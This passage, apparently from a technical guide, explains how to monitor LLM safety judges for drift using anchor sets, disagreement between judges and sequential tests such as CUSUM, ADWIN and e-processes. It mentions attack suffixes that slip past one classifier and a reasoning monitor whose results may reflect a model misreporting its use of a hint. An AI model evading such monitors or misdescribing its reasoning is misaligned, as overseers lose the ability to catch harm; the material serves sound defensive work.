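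The paper compared concordance with accuracy for each of its 100 harmful requests and found no reliable connection. On several requests the judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong. Their mistakes also overlapped heavily. One judge was right on 54% of all outputs in a balanced sample, but on only 17% of those that all the other judges got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, the two figures would have been about the same. The sample was unusually hard, but Yang and colleagues also found correlated errors on ordinary answer pairs.

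Disagreement between classifiers is more informative. The suffixes in Leong's small experiment did not target Llama Guard, which gave the same attack prompts an average harm score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for normal traffic. A team that looked at prompts on which the two classifiers disagreed would have found many of the attacks.

Changes in agreement between judges can also help detect drift. If a hosted judge and two self-hosted ones with fixed weights usually agree on 95% of outputs, and the hosted one starts to differ from both on 12%, either it has changed or the new outputs affect it differently. But an attack that exploits a blind spot shared by all three won't lower their agreement.

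### Degrading the input on purpose

Instead of waiting for the inputs to change, a team can change them itself and check whether the judge responds as it should. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose the following test:

1. Measure the judge's accuracy on a set of labelled items.
2. Add noise to the items at several levels of severity, and run the judge several times at each level.
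3. Fit a straight line to accuracy against severity.
4. Trust the judge on this task only if the line slopes downwards by more than chance would explain.

A judge that does equally well when its input is badly damaged can't be relying on the input's content. It may be using a shortcut or have memorised the answers.

Khomiakov and Frellsen tested GPT-5 mini with five runs at each noise level. For text, they dropped words and added typing errors in four standard sentiment classification datasets. Accuracy fell as expected on all four, by about 21 to 42 points between no noise and the maximum. For tables of numbers, it fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification tasks. The model's median accuracy on clean data was 62% on the tasks where noise made no difference and 69% on the others, but the interval for the gap included zero. Failing the test therefore suggests a bad judge but doesn't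 prove it. The noise may have been too weak, or the model may have been guessing from the start.

The test measures accuracy, so it needs labels, but a team can reuse its anchor set. Repeating the test each month might reveal a change that would not show up on clean items. If heavy typing errors lower the judge's accuracy by 10 points in January and 25 in June, the judge has become more error-prone on garbled text, even if its accuracy on clean text is the same.

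Adding random typing errors to replies is a crude way to test a safety judge, because a misspelt recipe for a poison is still harmful. A more relevant test would remove the harm in stages, for example by deleting the quantities, then deleting the method, and finally replacing the whole reply with a refusal. The judge's harm score should fall at each stage. People would need to check the edited versions once, and the team could then reuse them indefinitely. Such tests cover only the changes that someone thought to make.

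### A failure that leaves no trace

All these signals can stay flat while a judge gets much worse. In an earlier example, a judge's true-positive rate fell from 90% to 70% while its false-positive rate rose from 5% to 7.2%, and its flagged share didn't move. The table applies those rates to 10,000 outputs a month, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 900 | 700 |
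| Harmless outputs flagged | 450 | 650 |
| Total flagged | 1,350 (13.5%) | 1,350 (13.5%) |
| Harmful outputs missed | 100 | 300 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 52% |

Drift can leave the whole distribution of scores unchanged, not just the flagged share. Suppose 200 harmful outputs swap scores with 200 harmless ones, so that the harmful ones now score low and the harmless ones score high. Each score then occurs exactly as often as before, so the stability index and the KS gap are zero, and the average confidence and ATC's estimate of accuracy don't change. If the target system writes the same kinds of text as before, MMD doesn't detect the change either.

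In this case the team could still catch the change without new labels by having the judge regrade its anchor set. But the same table could also result from a change in the company's policy, with no change in the judge. Suppose that under the new policy, 200 of the flagged outputs count as harmless and 200 of the unflagged ones count as harmful. Every text, score and verdict stays the same, and regrading the anchors reproduces the old verdicts. No calculation on these data can reveal the 300 missed outputs, because only the labels people would give the outputs have changed.

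### Deciding which outputs people should label

Unlabelled signals are most useful for choosing which outputs to send to human reviewers. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new data from old, then checked the original classifier's accuracy on the items the second one most clearly identified as new. This separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with far fewer labels than a full check. A safety team can similarly send reviewers new clusters of text, outputs on which judges disagree, and outputs with unusually low confidence.

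Selecting outputs this way can uncover many more harmful ones per label. Suppose a second judge flags 400 of the 8,650 outputs that the first judge passed in the example above, including 150 of the 300 harmful ones it missed. Labelling 100 of those 400 would uncover about 38 harmful outputs, whereas labelling 100 chosen at random from all 8,650 would uncover three or four.

But both judges passed the other 150 outputs, so to find those the team has to label a random share of the negative verdicts, including confident ones on which all judges agree. This is the most expensive part of the work. In the example, the share of harmful outputs among those the judge passed rises from 1.2% to 3.5%. A random sample of 100 would contain about one harmful output before the change and three or four after it, a difference too small to notice reliably. A sample of 500 would contain about 6 before and 17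 after, which is usually a large enough difference. Positive verdicts need fewer labels, since 100 are normally enough to notice that the share of correct flags has fallen from 67% to 52%.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working system of this kind at a video service, where a judge checks short texts that explain why a title is recommended. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations. The sample keeps fixed proportions of explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after a revision and rejected, so that weeks are comparable. It favours recently added titles, where drift is most likely. A safety team that favours some outputs in this way should record each output's chance of selection to weight the results correctly.

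The service raises an alert if the judge's rate of agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the individual raters' average. If three raters agree with the majority on 96%, 94% and 92% of items, the judge has to reach 90%. If their rates drop to 96%, 88% and 80% in a harder week, the judge only has to reach 72%. This avoids raising an alert over items that people also find difficult, but in a safety evaluation it would tolerate more missed harm when outputs are harder to judge. A fixed minimum true-positive rate would be a sensible addition. The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the service's ability to catch real drift is still unproven.

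The service's reviewers also read the outputs and found problems that the agreement figures didn't show. For example, some explanations compared two stand-up specials with the same tags but very different cultural backgrounds, and some met every criterion but were still confusing. When a problem recurs, the service revises the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. Safety reviewers likewise need a way to report an output that seems harmful even though the policy doesn't cover it.

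## Monitoring continuously without constant false alarms

The tests described so far compare two fixed sets of results, such as a judge's verdicts on the anchors in January and in June. If the judge changed in February, nobody would notice until June. A team can detect the change sooner by having the judge regrade a few randomly chosen anchors every day and checking the results as they arrive. But ordinary statistical tests raise too many false alarms when they are rerun this way.

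### Why repeated tests go wrong

If the judge never changes, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time a team runs it on new data. Twelve monthly tests on separate samples then have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, and 52 weekly tests have a 93% chance. With daily tests, a false alarm within a year is almost certain, as Farran points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026).

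The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly when each check retests all the data collected so far, because each dataset overlaps with the one before. It still reaches about 19% after 10 equally spaced checks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the checks never stop. This is because the gap between the observed and expected error rates, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed limit.

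Waiting until the end of a planned period to test calibration can hide a bias. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of forecasts. If the forecaster notices a strong bias after six months and tests it then, the ordinary p-value is invalid, because the data influenced the date of the test. If the forecaster waits for the full year, an opposite bias in the second half may cancel out the first one.

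False alarms also increase with the number of harm categories a team tracks, as they do when it compares two judges. The workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* warns that false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts.

If the number of checks is small and known in advance, a team can divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated 36 monthly checks and found that dividing the rate this way gave confidence intervals about as narrow as those from methods designed for continuous monitoring. A team that checks monthly for three years may need nothing more elaborate. The methods below are for teams that check daily or don't know when the evaluation will end.

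### False alarms and detection delay

A detector that reacts to weaker evidence catches changes sooner but raises more false alarms. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists the two usual measures of this trade-off. The average run length is how many observations an unchanged process produces, on average, before a false alarm. The detection delay is how many observations pass between a real change and the alarm.

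Some methods instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5% over the whole evaluation. This is a much stronger guarantee than a long average run length, under which false alarms still occur from time to time.

If one in every 100 items a judge grades is an anchor, a detection delay of 70 anchors means the judge produces about 7,000 verdicts after it changes and before anyone notices.

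### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart dates from 1954 and comes from factory quality control. Applied to anchors, it works as follows:

1. Record each verdict as X = 1 if it disagrees with the human label and X = 0 if it agrees.
2. Subtract the baseline error rate μ and an allowance K, which is half of the smallest rise that the team wants to detect quickly.
3. Add the result to a running total U, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
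4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit H.

As a formula:

U = max(0, previous U + X − μ − K)

Suppose the baseline error rate is 10% and the team wants to detect a rise to 20%. K is then 0.05, so each error adds 0.85 to the total and each correct verdict subtracts 0.15. While the error rate stays at 10%, the total loses 0.05 per anchor on average and keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises to 20%, the total gains 0.05 per anchor on average and reaches a limit of 4 within about 80 anchors on average.

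The team therefore has to specify the baseline, the smallest important rise and the limit, H. To set H, it can simulate an unchanged judge many times and pick the value that gives an acceptable average run length.

Drift-detection software often includes the Page–Hinkley test, which keeps a running total without resetting it and raises an alarm when the total is more than H above its lowest value so far. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that this is mathematically the same as CUSUM. The main difference in practice is the baseline. Quality engineers use a target or a separate initial sample, whereas drift software usually uses the average of all observations so far. If a judge's errors increase gradually over several months, that average rises too and hides part of the change.

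A drift detector's default settings can be useless. Farran ran several detectors from a popular software library on simulated streams of prediction errors, and Page–Hinkley, with its default settings, raised an alarm in 99.6% of the streams before anything had changed.

### Adaptive windows

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) doesn't require a baseline. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. According to the survey *One or two things we know about concept drift*, ADWIN looks for the split where the two averages differ most and dates the change to that point. When the difference is too large to be chance, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the results are stable and shrinks after a change.

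The team only has to choose a confidence value, δ, which controls how large a difference counts as a change. *Driftage*, a software framework built on ADWIN, tunes δ separately for each data stream because no single value suits them all.

The price of specifying so little is that ADWIN needs more data. With n results in the window, n₁ in the older part and n₂ in the newer, the original threshold for the difference is

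√(ln(4n/δ) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) / 2)

At δ = 0.05, detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 20% takes about 1,200 anchors on each side of the split. Practical versions use a less cautious threshold and need fewer. The error limit applies only to individual windows. Farran notes that the chance of a false alarm grows as the stream continues, because the number of implicit tests keeps growing.

ADWIN still did well in Farran's simulations. It raised a false alarm in only 0.9% of streams of 2,500 observations with no change, and it detected abrupt changes after 27 observations on average. These changes were large, so ADWIN could still take a long time to detect a subtle one.

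Clinical researchers have used adaptive windows to monitor calibration. Their system updates a curve of predicted against observed risk as each patient's outcome arrives, and uses an adaptive window to detect when the gap between them grows. Each alert includes the window of recent data. In simulations, this data came mostly from patients seen after the drift began, who are the ones needed to recalibrate the model. A judge could be monitored the same way, with human labels as the outcomes, but only if labels arrived steadily.

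A fixed window is simpler but requires more choices. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, checked a COVID-19 model on the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever its calibration error exceeded 0.03. Without updates, the error rose from 0.047 in the first validation to 0.119 later, while the model's ability to rank patients hardly changed. Updating reduced the error to 0.016. The error already exceeded the threshold in the first validation, so the rule served more as a standard for acceptable calibration than as a test for change.

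### Betting against "no change"

An e-process measures evidence through a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the judge has got worse. The odds are fair if the judge hasn't changed, so a large fortune is evidence that it has.

Take anchors with a baseline error rate of 10%. For each anchor, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 2 if the judge makes an error and by 0.889 if the verdict is correct. If the judge is unchanged, the expected factor is

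0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1

so the gambler gains nothing on average. The team raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

| Results so far | Wealth |
| --- | --- |
| 5 errors in the first 5 anchors | 32 |
| 10 errors in 100 anchors | 0.03 |
| 20 errors in 100 anchors | 85 |

If the error rate rises to 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.889 = 0.0444 per anchor. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the wealth takes about 67 anchors to reach 20.

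The false-alarm limit comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair game that starts with 1 unit, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. This is because a gambler who stops on reaching 20 still leaves with at most 1 unit on average, so the chance of leaving with 20 can't exceed 5%. The team can therefore check the wealth after every anchor and stop whenever it likes.

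The size of the bet affects the delay but not the guarantee. The factors 2 and 0.889 are ideal for a rise to 20%, because they are the ratios of each result's probability at 20% to its probability at 10%. If the error rate rises only to 15%, the alarm takes about 780 anchors, compared with 245 for a bet designed for 15%. Below about 14.5%, the original bet tends to lose money over time and will probably never raise an alarm. Teams usually don't know how large the change will be, so practical methods adjust each bet based on the results so far. They must set each bet before its result is known, or the game is no longer fair.

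Harmful and harmless anchors need separate bets, because opposite changes in their error rates can cancel out. Betting on a rise and a fall in each error rate makes four bets, so the alarm threshold must rise from 20 to 80 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. Detecting a rise in the rate of missed harm from 10% to 20% then takes about 99 harmful anchors instead of 67.

### Changes that come late

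The basic e-process is slow to detect a change that comes late in a long evaluation. While the judge is unchanged, the fixed bet gradually reduces the gambler's wealth, which has to recover after a change before an alarm can occur. After 1,000 anchors without a change, the wealth is typically about 10⁻¹⁶, and if the judge then changes, an alarm takes about 890 more anchors.

One remedy is to divide the starting money among gamblers who begin at different times. PITMonitor, Farran's method, gives half to a gambler who starts with the first observation, a sixth to one who starts with the second, a twelfth to the next, and so on. These shares add up to 1, so the 5% limit still holds. Gamblers who start late have less money, so they need stronger evidence, but they haven't lost any of it on earlier observations.

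The other remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the e-process into a CUSUM chart. The detector then reacts quickly whenever drift begins, but adding wealth makes the game unfair, so false alarms will eventually occur. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo prove that such restarted bets still have a guaranteed minimum average run length (the expected time to a false alarm), even when the team doesn't know the exact distribution of the results.

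For the bets above, the approximate delays after a rise from 10% to 20% are:

| Method | Change at the start | After 100 anchors | After 1,000 anchors | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bet, never restarted | 67 | 150 | 890 | At most a 5% chance, ever |
| Money divided among start dates | At most 83 | At most 280 | At most 380 | At most a 5% chance, ever |
| Wealth topped up to 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | One per 600 anchors or so |

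At ten anchors a day, the last method would raise a false alarm about every two months. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to regrading the whole anchor set. If an alarm stops a release, the 5% limit is probably worth the longer delay.

### Li's comparison of detectors

In *Who Drifted* (June 2026), Li compared an e-process with two alternatives on the same stream of anchor results. Each run had 1,200 items, with an anchor after every five, and the judge changed after item 300. The changes tested included switching to another version of Gemini and giving the original judge a stricter prompt. Li repeated each condition 60 times on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of assistant replies.

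| Detector | False alarms, unchanged judge | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected | Median delay, new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling z-test at 5% | 75% | 73% | 73% | 130 items |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 555 items |
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% | 498 items |

In 16 of the 60 runs, the z-test raised an alarm before the judge changed, so its speed is less impressive than it looks. It caught the change in the other 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that it works, because it usually raises an alarm even when the judge doesn't change. The e-process's delay of 498 items corresponds to about 100 anchors.

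On a second dataset of summaries, the e-process detected the new version in 83% of runs, while Page–Hinkley detected it in 40%. The z-test's false-alarm rate was 67%.

The evidence against repeated z-tests is strong because theory also predicts their failure. The gap between the e-process and Page–Hinkley is less certain. CUSUM is close to the best possible detector when its settings match the change, and the arithmetic above shows how similar it is to a bet. Li set the Page–Hinkley threshold using 60 unchanged streams, but a version tuned for a smaller shift might have caught more than 8%. It is fairer to conclude that the e-process did well without this tuning.

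Li is the only author, and the data are general quality ratings rather than safety verdicts. The change came after only 60 anchors, so the experiment didn't test the e-process after a long period without change.

### When the baseline is itself an estimate

Li's unchanged judge returned stored scores, so its baseline on the anchors was exact. A live judge's verdicts vary slightly from run to run. Suppose its long-run error rate on the anchors is 12%, but the single run used for the baseline measured 10%. Its error rate will then tend to stay above the baseline even if the judge never changes, and a well-chosen bet would raise an alarm after about 1,400 anchors. More data makes this false alarm more certain, because the test assumes an error rate of 10% and the true rate is 12%.

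An error of this size is common. If 16% of verdicts differ between two runs, as with the noisier judge in the noise-floor example, the error rate from one run over 200 anchors is typically two percentage points off the long-run rate. Averaging ten runs reduces the gap to about 0.6 points, which delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it.

A tolerance band solves the problem. The team tests whether the error rate is at most 13% or 15%, instead of whether it is still exactly 10%. The team sets fair odds at the edge of the band, so the bet loses money on average at any lower rate. The method in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) likewise controls false alarms across the tolerated range instead of at a single value.

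The table shows the cost for bets designed to detect a rise to 20%:

| Highest tolerated error rate | Delay if errors rise to 20% | Delay if errors rise to 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (no band) | 67 anchors | 24 anchors |
| 13% | 157 anchors | 42 anchors |
| 15% | 330 anchors | 68 anchors |

A wider band also means that a real but small deterioration may never raise an alarm. Before looking at the data, the team should therefore decide how much additional missed harm it can accept.

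The width has to cover both this acceptable deterioration and the uncertainty of the baseline. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the baseline plus a tolerance. If the baseline bound has a 1% chance of being wrong and the current bound has a 4% chance of being wrong at any point during monitoring, the total false-alarm risk is at most 5%. Xu does something similar for the calibration slope of a mortgage model. The initial estimate was 0.759, and subtracting a tolerance of 0.10 from the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.746, put the alarm boundary at 0.646.

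### Testing calibration directly

Anchor errors show whether the verdicts have changed. To monitor confidence as well, a team can set the odds from the judge's probabilities. At 90% confidence, this gives the bet in the earlier example.

The bet can vary with the confidence of each verdict. Suppose the gambler believes that the judge's log-odds are twice as extreme as they should be. A stated 99% then really means 91%, and a stated 90% means 75%. The factor for each verdict is the gambler's probability of the result divided by the judge's:

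| Stated confidence | Factor if wrong | Factor if right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 9.1 | 0.92 |

One mistake at 99% confidence counts for much more than one at 90%, so the bet is especially sensitive to confident misses.

The e-processes in Arnold and colleagues' paper test whether forecasts are calibrated, not whether their calibration has changed. Many LLM judges would fail such a test immediately. Hu's open models, for example, had calibration slopes far below 1. The team therefore has to either recalibrate the judge's confidence before monitoring it this way or test for change instead.

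Franck and colleagues take the first approach. They recalibrate a model's probabilities, then run a CUSUM chart that compares two explanations of each outcome, either that the probabilities are still right or that their log-odds need a specified shift or stretch. In simulations, calibrated predictions gave a false alarm after 205 to 234 time points on average, while miscalibrated ones triggered the chart after 14 to 43. Franck and colleagues chose this setting to save computing time, although such frequent false alarms would be impractical.

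They also tested a much stricter setting on an image classifier that distinguished vehicles from animals and had not been trained on planes or birds. The chart raised no alarms over 8,000 familiar images but raised one after 47 images of planes and birds. The equivalent for a judge would be a new type of attack, though people would have to label those 47 outputs before the chart could raise an alarm.

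PITMonitor takes the second approach. It records where each outcome falls within the model's predicted range and bets that the pattern of these positions will change. A consistently miscalibrated model raises no alarm, and the team needs no initial baseline. In Farran's simulations, PITMonitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and detected an abrupt change after 77 observations on average. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms and detected the change sooner, so PITMonitor's advantage in this test was its guarantee. When the change began in one part of the data and spread, PITMonitor took 1,919 observations to detect it, while ADWIN took 115.

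PITMonitor may also miss a change after a long stable period, because new observations become part of the history it compares against. It raises an alarm whether calibration improves or worsens, so the team has to inspect the data to find out which happened.

Xu's method separates changes in how often an outcome occurs from changes in how well a model's scores distinguish cases. When interest rates fall, more mortgage borrowers repay early, but the model's scores may still distinguish borrowers equally well. Xu removes the effect of the overall level by taking the monthly number of repayments as given and looking only at which borrowers repaid. Similarly, in a safety evaluation, a safer target system lowers the prevalence of harm without changing the judge.

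An example with two outputs shows why this works. Suppose a judge assigns log-odds of harm of 2 to the first output and 0 to the second, and people find that exactly one is harmful. If the calibration slope is 1, the chance that the first is the harmful one is e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. If the slope has fallen to 0.5, the chance is 73%. The intercept cancels out, so a change in prevalence that moves only the intercept doesn't affect these probabilities.

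Xu monitored two versions of a mortgage model from January 2016, one frozen and one retrained yearly. By January 2018, the level had moved outside its tolerance for both, but the test for a slope below 0.646 never raised an alarm. A more sensitive rule, which looks for any change in slope, flagged a decline in the frozen model in April 2018. This rule guarantees an average of only 20 months between false alarms, but when Xu simulated 116 months with a constant slope, it raised an alarm in 2% to 4% of runs.

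The method needs enough events each month, so Xu used only months with at least five repayments. If 1% of the outputs a judge scores are harmful, finding five harmful ones a month requires people to label about 500 randomly chosen outputs.

### Monitoring with few labels

Zhang and colleagues reduce the need for human labels by adding estimated labels from another model. For a safety judge, a second judge could grade a large unlabelled sample, and the labelled items would correct its bias:

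estimated error rate = rate according to the second judge on unlabelled items + (human rate − second judge's rate on labelled items)

For example, the second judge might mark 12% of the first judge's unlabelled verdicts wrong. If people mark 9% of the verdicts on the labelled items wrong and the second judge marks 11% of them wrong, the first judge's estimated error rate is 12% + 9% − 11% = 10%. A bad second judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the false-alarm limit still holds.

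The saving was modest in a test on a small question-answering language model. Each step provided 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled answers. Harder questions pushed the true error rate above the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm around step 500, and the version using only human labels did so around step 530. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms. With adaptive weighting, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest model. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is too high for most safety teams.

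Part of the delay occurs because the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. If a judge has a 10% error rate for 1,000 steps and then a 20% error rate, the average takes another 429 steps to pass 13%, even if every error is known. A team that monitors for months should restart the average regularly and divide its false-alarm allowance among the restarts.

Human labels also take time. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) cites work on tracking a model's risk with delayed labels. Such methods can keep the false-alarm limit valid, but if reviewers take two weeks to label an output, any alarm that depends on their labels comes at least two weeks after the change. Regraded anchors avoid this delay because people have already labelled them.

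## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When a judge's flag rate falls from 13.5% to 11.5%, the target system may have become safer or the judge may be missing more harm. A few extra measurements can usually distinguish between the two.

Ruling out mistakes in the evaluation itself is a useful first step. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. The model had not changed, but OpenAI had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

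### Frozen anchors as a control

The target system can't affect the frozen anchors, so a shift in their scores beyond the noise floor points to a change in the judge's model, prompt, parser or serving setup.

Steady anchors are weaker evidence that the judge hasn't changed. Li's anchor test pools all topics, so a change confined to one topic is hard to detect. If a tenth of a team's harmful anchors concern self-harm and the judge's true-positive rate on those falls by 40 points, the overall rate falls by only four points. That is barely more than the normal variation of the steadier judge in the noise-floor example.

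### Li's rule for assigning blame

Li's procedure runs two monitors side by side. Both are e-processes, so the team can check them after every item.

1. The output monitor follows new outputs. A cheap judge grades all of them, and the strong judge also grades a random 30%. The monitor raises an alarm if quality falls clearly below its starting level on any combination of topic and grading criterion.
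2. The anchor monitor follows the strong judge. At every fifth position in the stream, the strong judge also grades a randomly chosen anchor. The monitor raises an alarm if the gap between its scores and the human labels shifts in either direction.
3. After an alarm from the output monitor, the team waits for a set number of further items before it assigns blame.

If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the wait ends, or is the only monitor to raise one, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If only the output monitor has raised an alarm by the end of the wait, the rule attributes the change to the target system.

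The wait is necessary because a change in the judge also affects the output monitor. A judge that becomes stricter gives lower scores to both new outputs and anchors, so either monitor may raise its alarm first. Suppose the output monitor raises its alarm at item 400 and the anchor monitor at item 650. With a 50-item wait, the rule would wrongly attribute the change to the target system at item 450. A 300-item wait would include the anchor alarm, so the rule would correctly attribute the change to the judge.

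More frequent anchors also help the anchor monitor raise an alarm first, while a more sensitive output monitor makes that less likely. In one of Li's tests, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the target system in 3% of runs with the least sensitive output monitor and 33% with the most sensitive one. A team that spends more on grading new outputs should therefore spend more on anchors too.

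Waiting for 300 items delays the explanation but not the alarm, so the team can take precautions in the meantime. At 10,000 outputs a month, the wait is less than a day.

When only the target system has changed, blaming the judge requires a false alarm on the anchors. Li's settings limit the chance of that to 10%, no matter how long monitoring continues. There is no such limit on the opposite mistake, blaming the target system for a change in the judge. Li claims one in the conclusion, but the proof doesn't cover this mistake, which occurred in 24% of runs in one condition of the experiments below.

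Which mistake is worse depends on whether the flagged share has risen or fallen. After a rise, wrongly blaming the judge means dismissing real harm. After a fall, wrongly crediting the target system means trusting a judge that misses harm, and only this mistake has no guaranteed limit.

### How often the rule was right

Li tested the procedure on HelpSteer2's assistant replies and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, with the same settings for both. The runs had the same length and change point as in the comparison of detectors, and there were again 60 runs per condition.

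In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. The table shows how many of the 60 runs detected this as a change in the judge:

| Anchors | Position used | Assistant replies | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Every 20th | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | Every 8th | 37 | 23 |
| 200 | Every 5th | 60 | 50 |

The sparsest setting allowed only 45 anchor gradings after the change, compared with 180 in the densest. Li varied the number of anchors and their frequency together, so we can't tell from the test which matters more. The result of 60 out of 60 is slightly higher than the 97% in Li's comparison of detectors, probably because that comparison excluded two runs in which the alarm came before the change.

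The rule never attributed the effects of the new judge version to the target system, but this is partly due to the test's design. The output monitor checks only for falling quality, and the new judge version gave mostly higher scores. A safety team has to monitor changes in both directions, so the rule may make this error in safety evaluations.

A stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the scores of new outputs as well. Li ran 60 streams in which only the prompt changed and 60 in which the target system got worse at the same time, and counted "judge" as the right answer in both. The table shows how many of the 120 runs gave that answer:

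| Wait | Assistant replies | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| 150 items | 102 | 119 |
| 300 items | 110 | 120 |

The rule did better on summaries because the stricter prompt lowered their scores more, so the anchor monitor raised its alarm sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370. (Li's text gives this result as 240 out of 240, but the table behind it has only 120 runs.)

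With too few anchors, the rule can attribute a change in the judge to the target system, which is a worse error than missing the change. Li also lowered the judge's scores artificially by 0.25, using 50 anchors, one at every 20th position, and a 50-item wait. Although only the judge had changed, the rule attributed the change to the target system in 48 of 60 runs on replies and 58 of 60 on summaries. With 200 anchors, one at every fifth position, it made this mistake in none of the runs on replies and five of those on summaries.

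When only the target system got worse, the denser setting correctly identified the change in 41 of 60 runs on replies, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the judge in two. On summaries, it identified the change in 56 runs, missed it in two and attributed it to the judge in two.

### What the procedure costs

Li's main configuration costs about 0.64 times as much as grading every output with the strong judge. The cheap judge grades every output at an eighth of the strong judge's cost per call, which adds 0.125. Grading 30% of outputs with the strong judge adds 0.30, and the anchors add 0.20. With a 300-item wait, the total was 0.68 to 0.71 on replies. A stripped-down version cost 0.21 but missed most real regressions. These figures exclude the cost of human labels.

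For a team that already grades everything with its strong judge, placing an anchor at every fifth position would raise grading costs by 20%. An anchor at every hundredth position would raise them by 1%, but the team would need about 10,000 outputs to detect a change like the new Gemini version.

### When an unchanged judge fails on new outputs

Li's output monitor treats a fall in the strong judge's scores as a real fall in quality. That assumption fails if the judge stays the same but the target system starts producing outputs that the judge grades inaccurately. The scores of new outputs then change while the anchor scores don't, so the rule attributes the change to the target system. Waiting longer or adding more anchors of the same kind wouldn't help, because the judge still grades those anchors as it did before.

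The HarmBench classifier's trouble with stories is an example. If a target system shifted to a narrative style, the judge's scores on an anchor set in the original style wouldn't change, so under the rule the target system would appear to have become safer. A new attack that triggers more of the judge's false positives, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes the target system appear less safe.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar problem. OpenAI tested whether a monitoring model could spot problems by reading another model's reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests. In one group, the monitor flagged reasoning that appeared to use a hint, but a separate model graded the final answers and found no effect of the hint, so the flags counted as false alarms.

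People who read these cases found many in which the reasoning did refer to the hint. OpenAI concluded that much of the measured decline may have come from this mismatch, although it couldn't rule out that the model overstated its use of the hint. It will leave both groups of tests out of future system cards until it has fixed them. Regrading old outputs might not have revealed the problem, which people found by reading the new model's outputs.

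### Checking the judge with fresh labels

To find such failures, people have to label a random sample of recent outputs, both flagged and unflagged. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this into a formal test. They fit a formula that predicts the reference label from the judge's score, using outputs from one system. For each new system or period, they collect about 50 to 200 more labels and calculate

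average error = average of (reference label − predicted label)

If this differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the old formula doesn't apply to the new outputs.

They tested the method on five AI assistants that answered the same 4,961 prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 provided the reference labels in place of people. A formula fitted on one assistant also worked for three others, including a larger model and one with a different prompt. It failed for the fifth, which was set up to give confusing, low-quality answers. It overestimated those answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge and the prompts were the same throughout, so only the new answers could have caused the failure.

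That failure was extreme, and 50 to 200 labels would miss many subtler ones. For the judge in the earlier examples, 200 random labels give an 80% chance of detecting an error of about four percentage points in the estimated share of harmful outputs. With 50 labels, the error has to be about eight points for the same chance of detection, which is nearly as large as the 10% prevalence.

The average error can also mislead a team about what changed. Additional misses and false alarms can cancel each other out, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking score bands separately when a team needs finer guarantees. The test can also fail even when the judge is as good as before, because a formula fitted in January underestimates the share of harmful outputs if that share has since risen.

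To tell whether the judge or the system changed, a team should use the fresh labels to estimate the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, then compare them with rates from a similar random sample taken at the start. The anchors are less suitable for this comparison because they are usually harder than ordinary outputs.

A judge should be checked separately on new kinds of output. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* reports that Netflix tests its judge on newly added titles as well as on the whole weekly sample. A safety team could do the same for new attacks, languages and versions of the target system.

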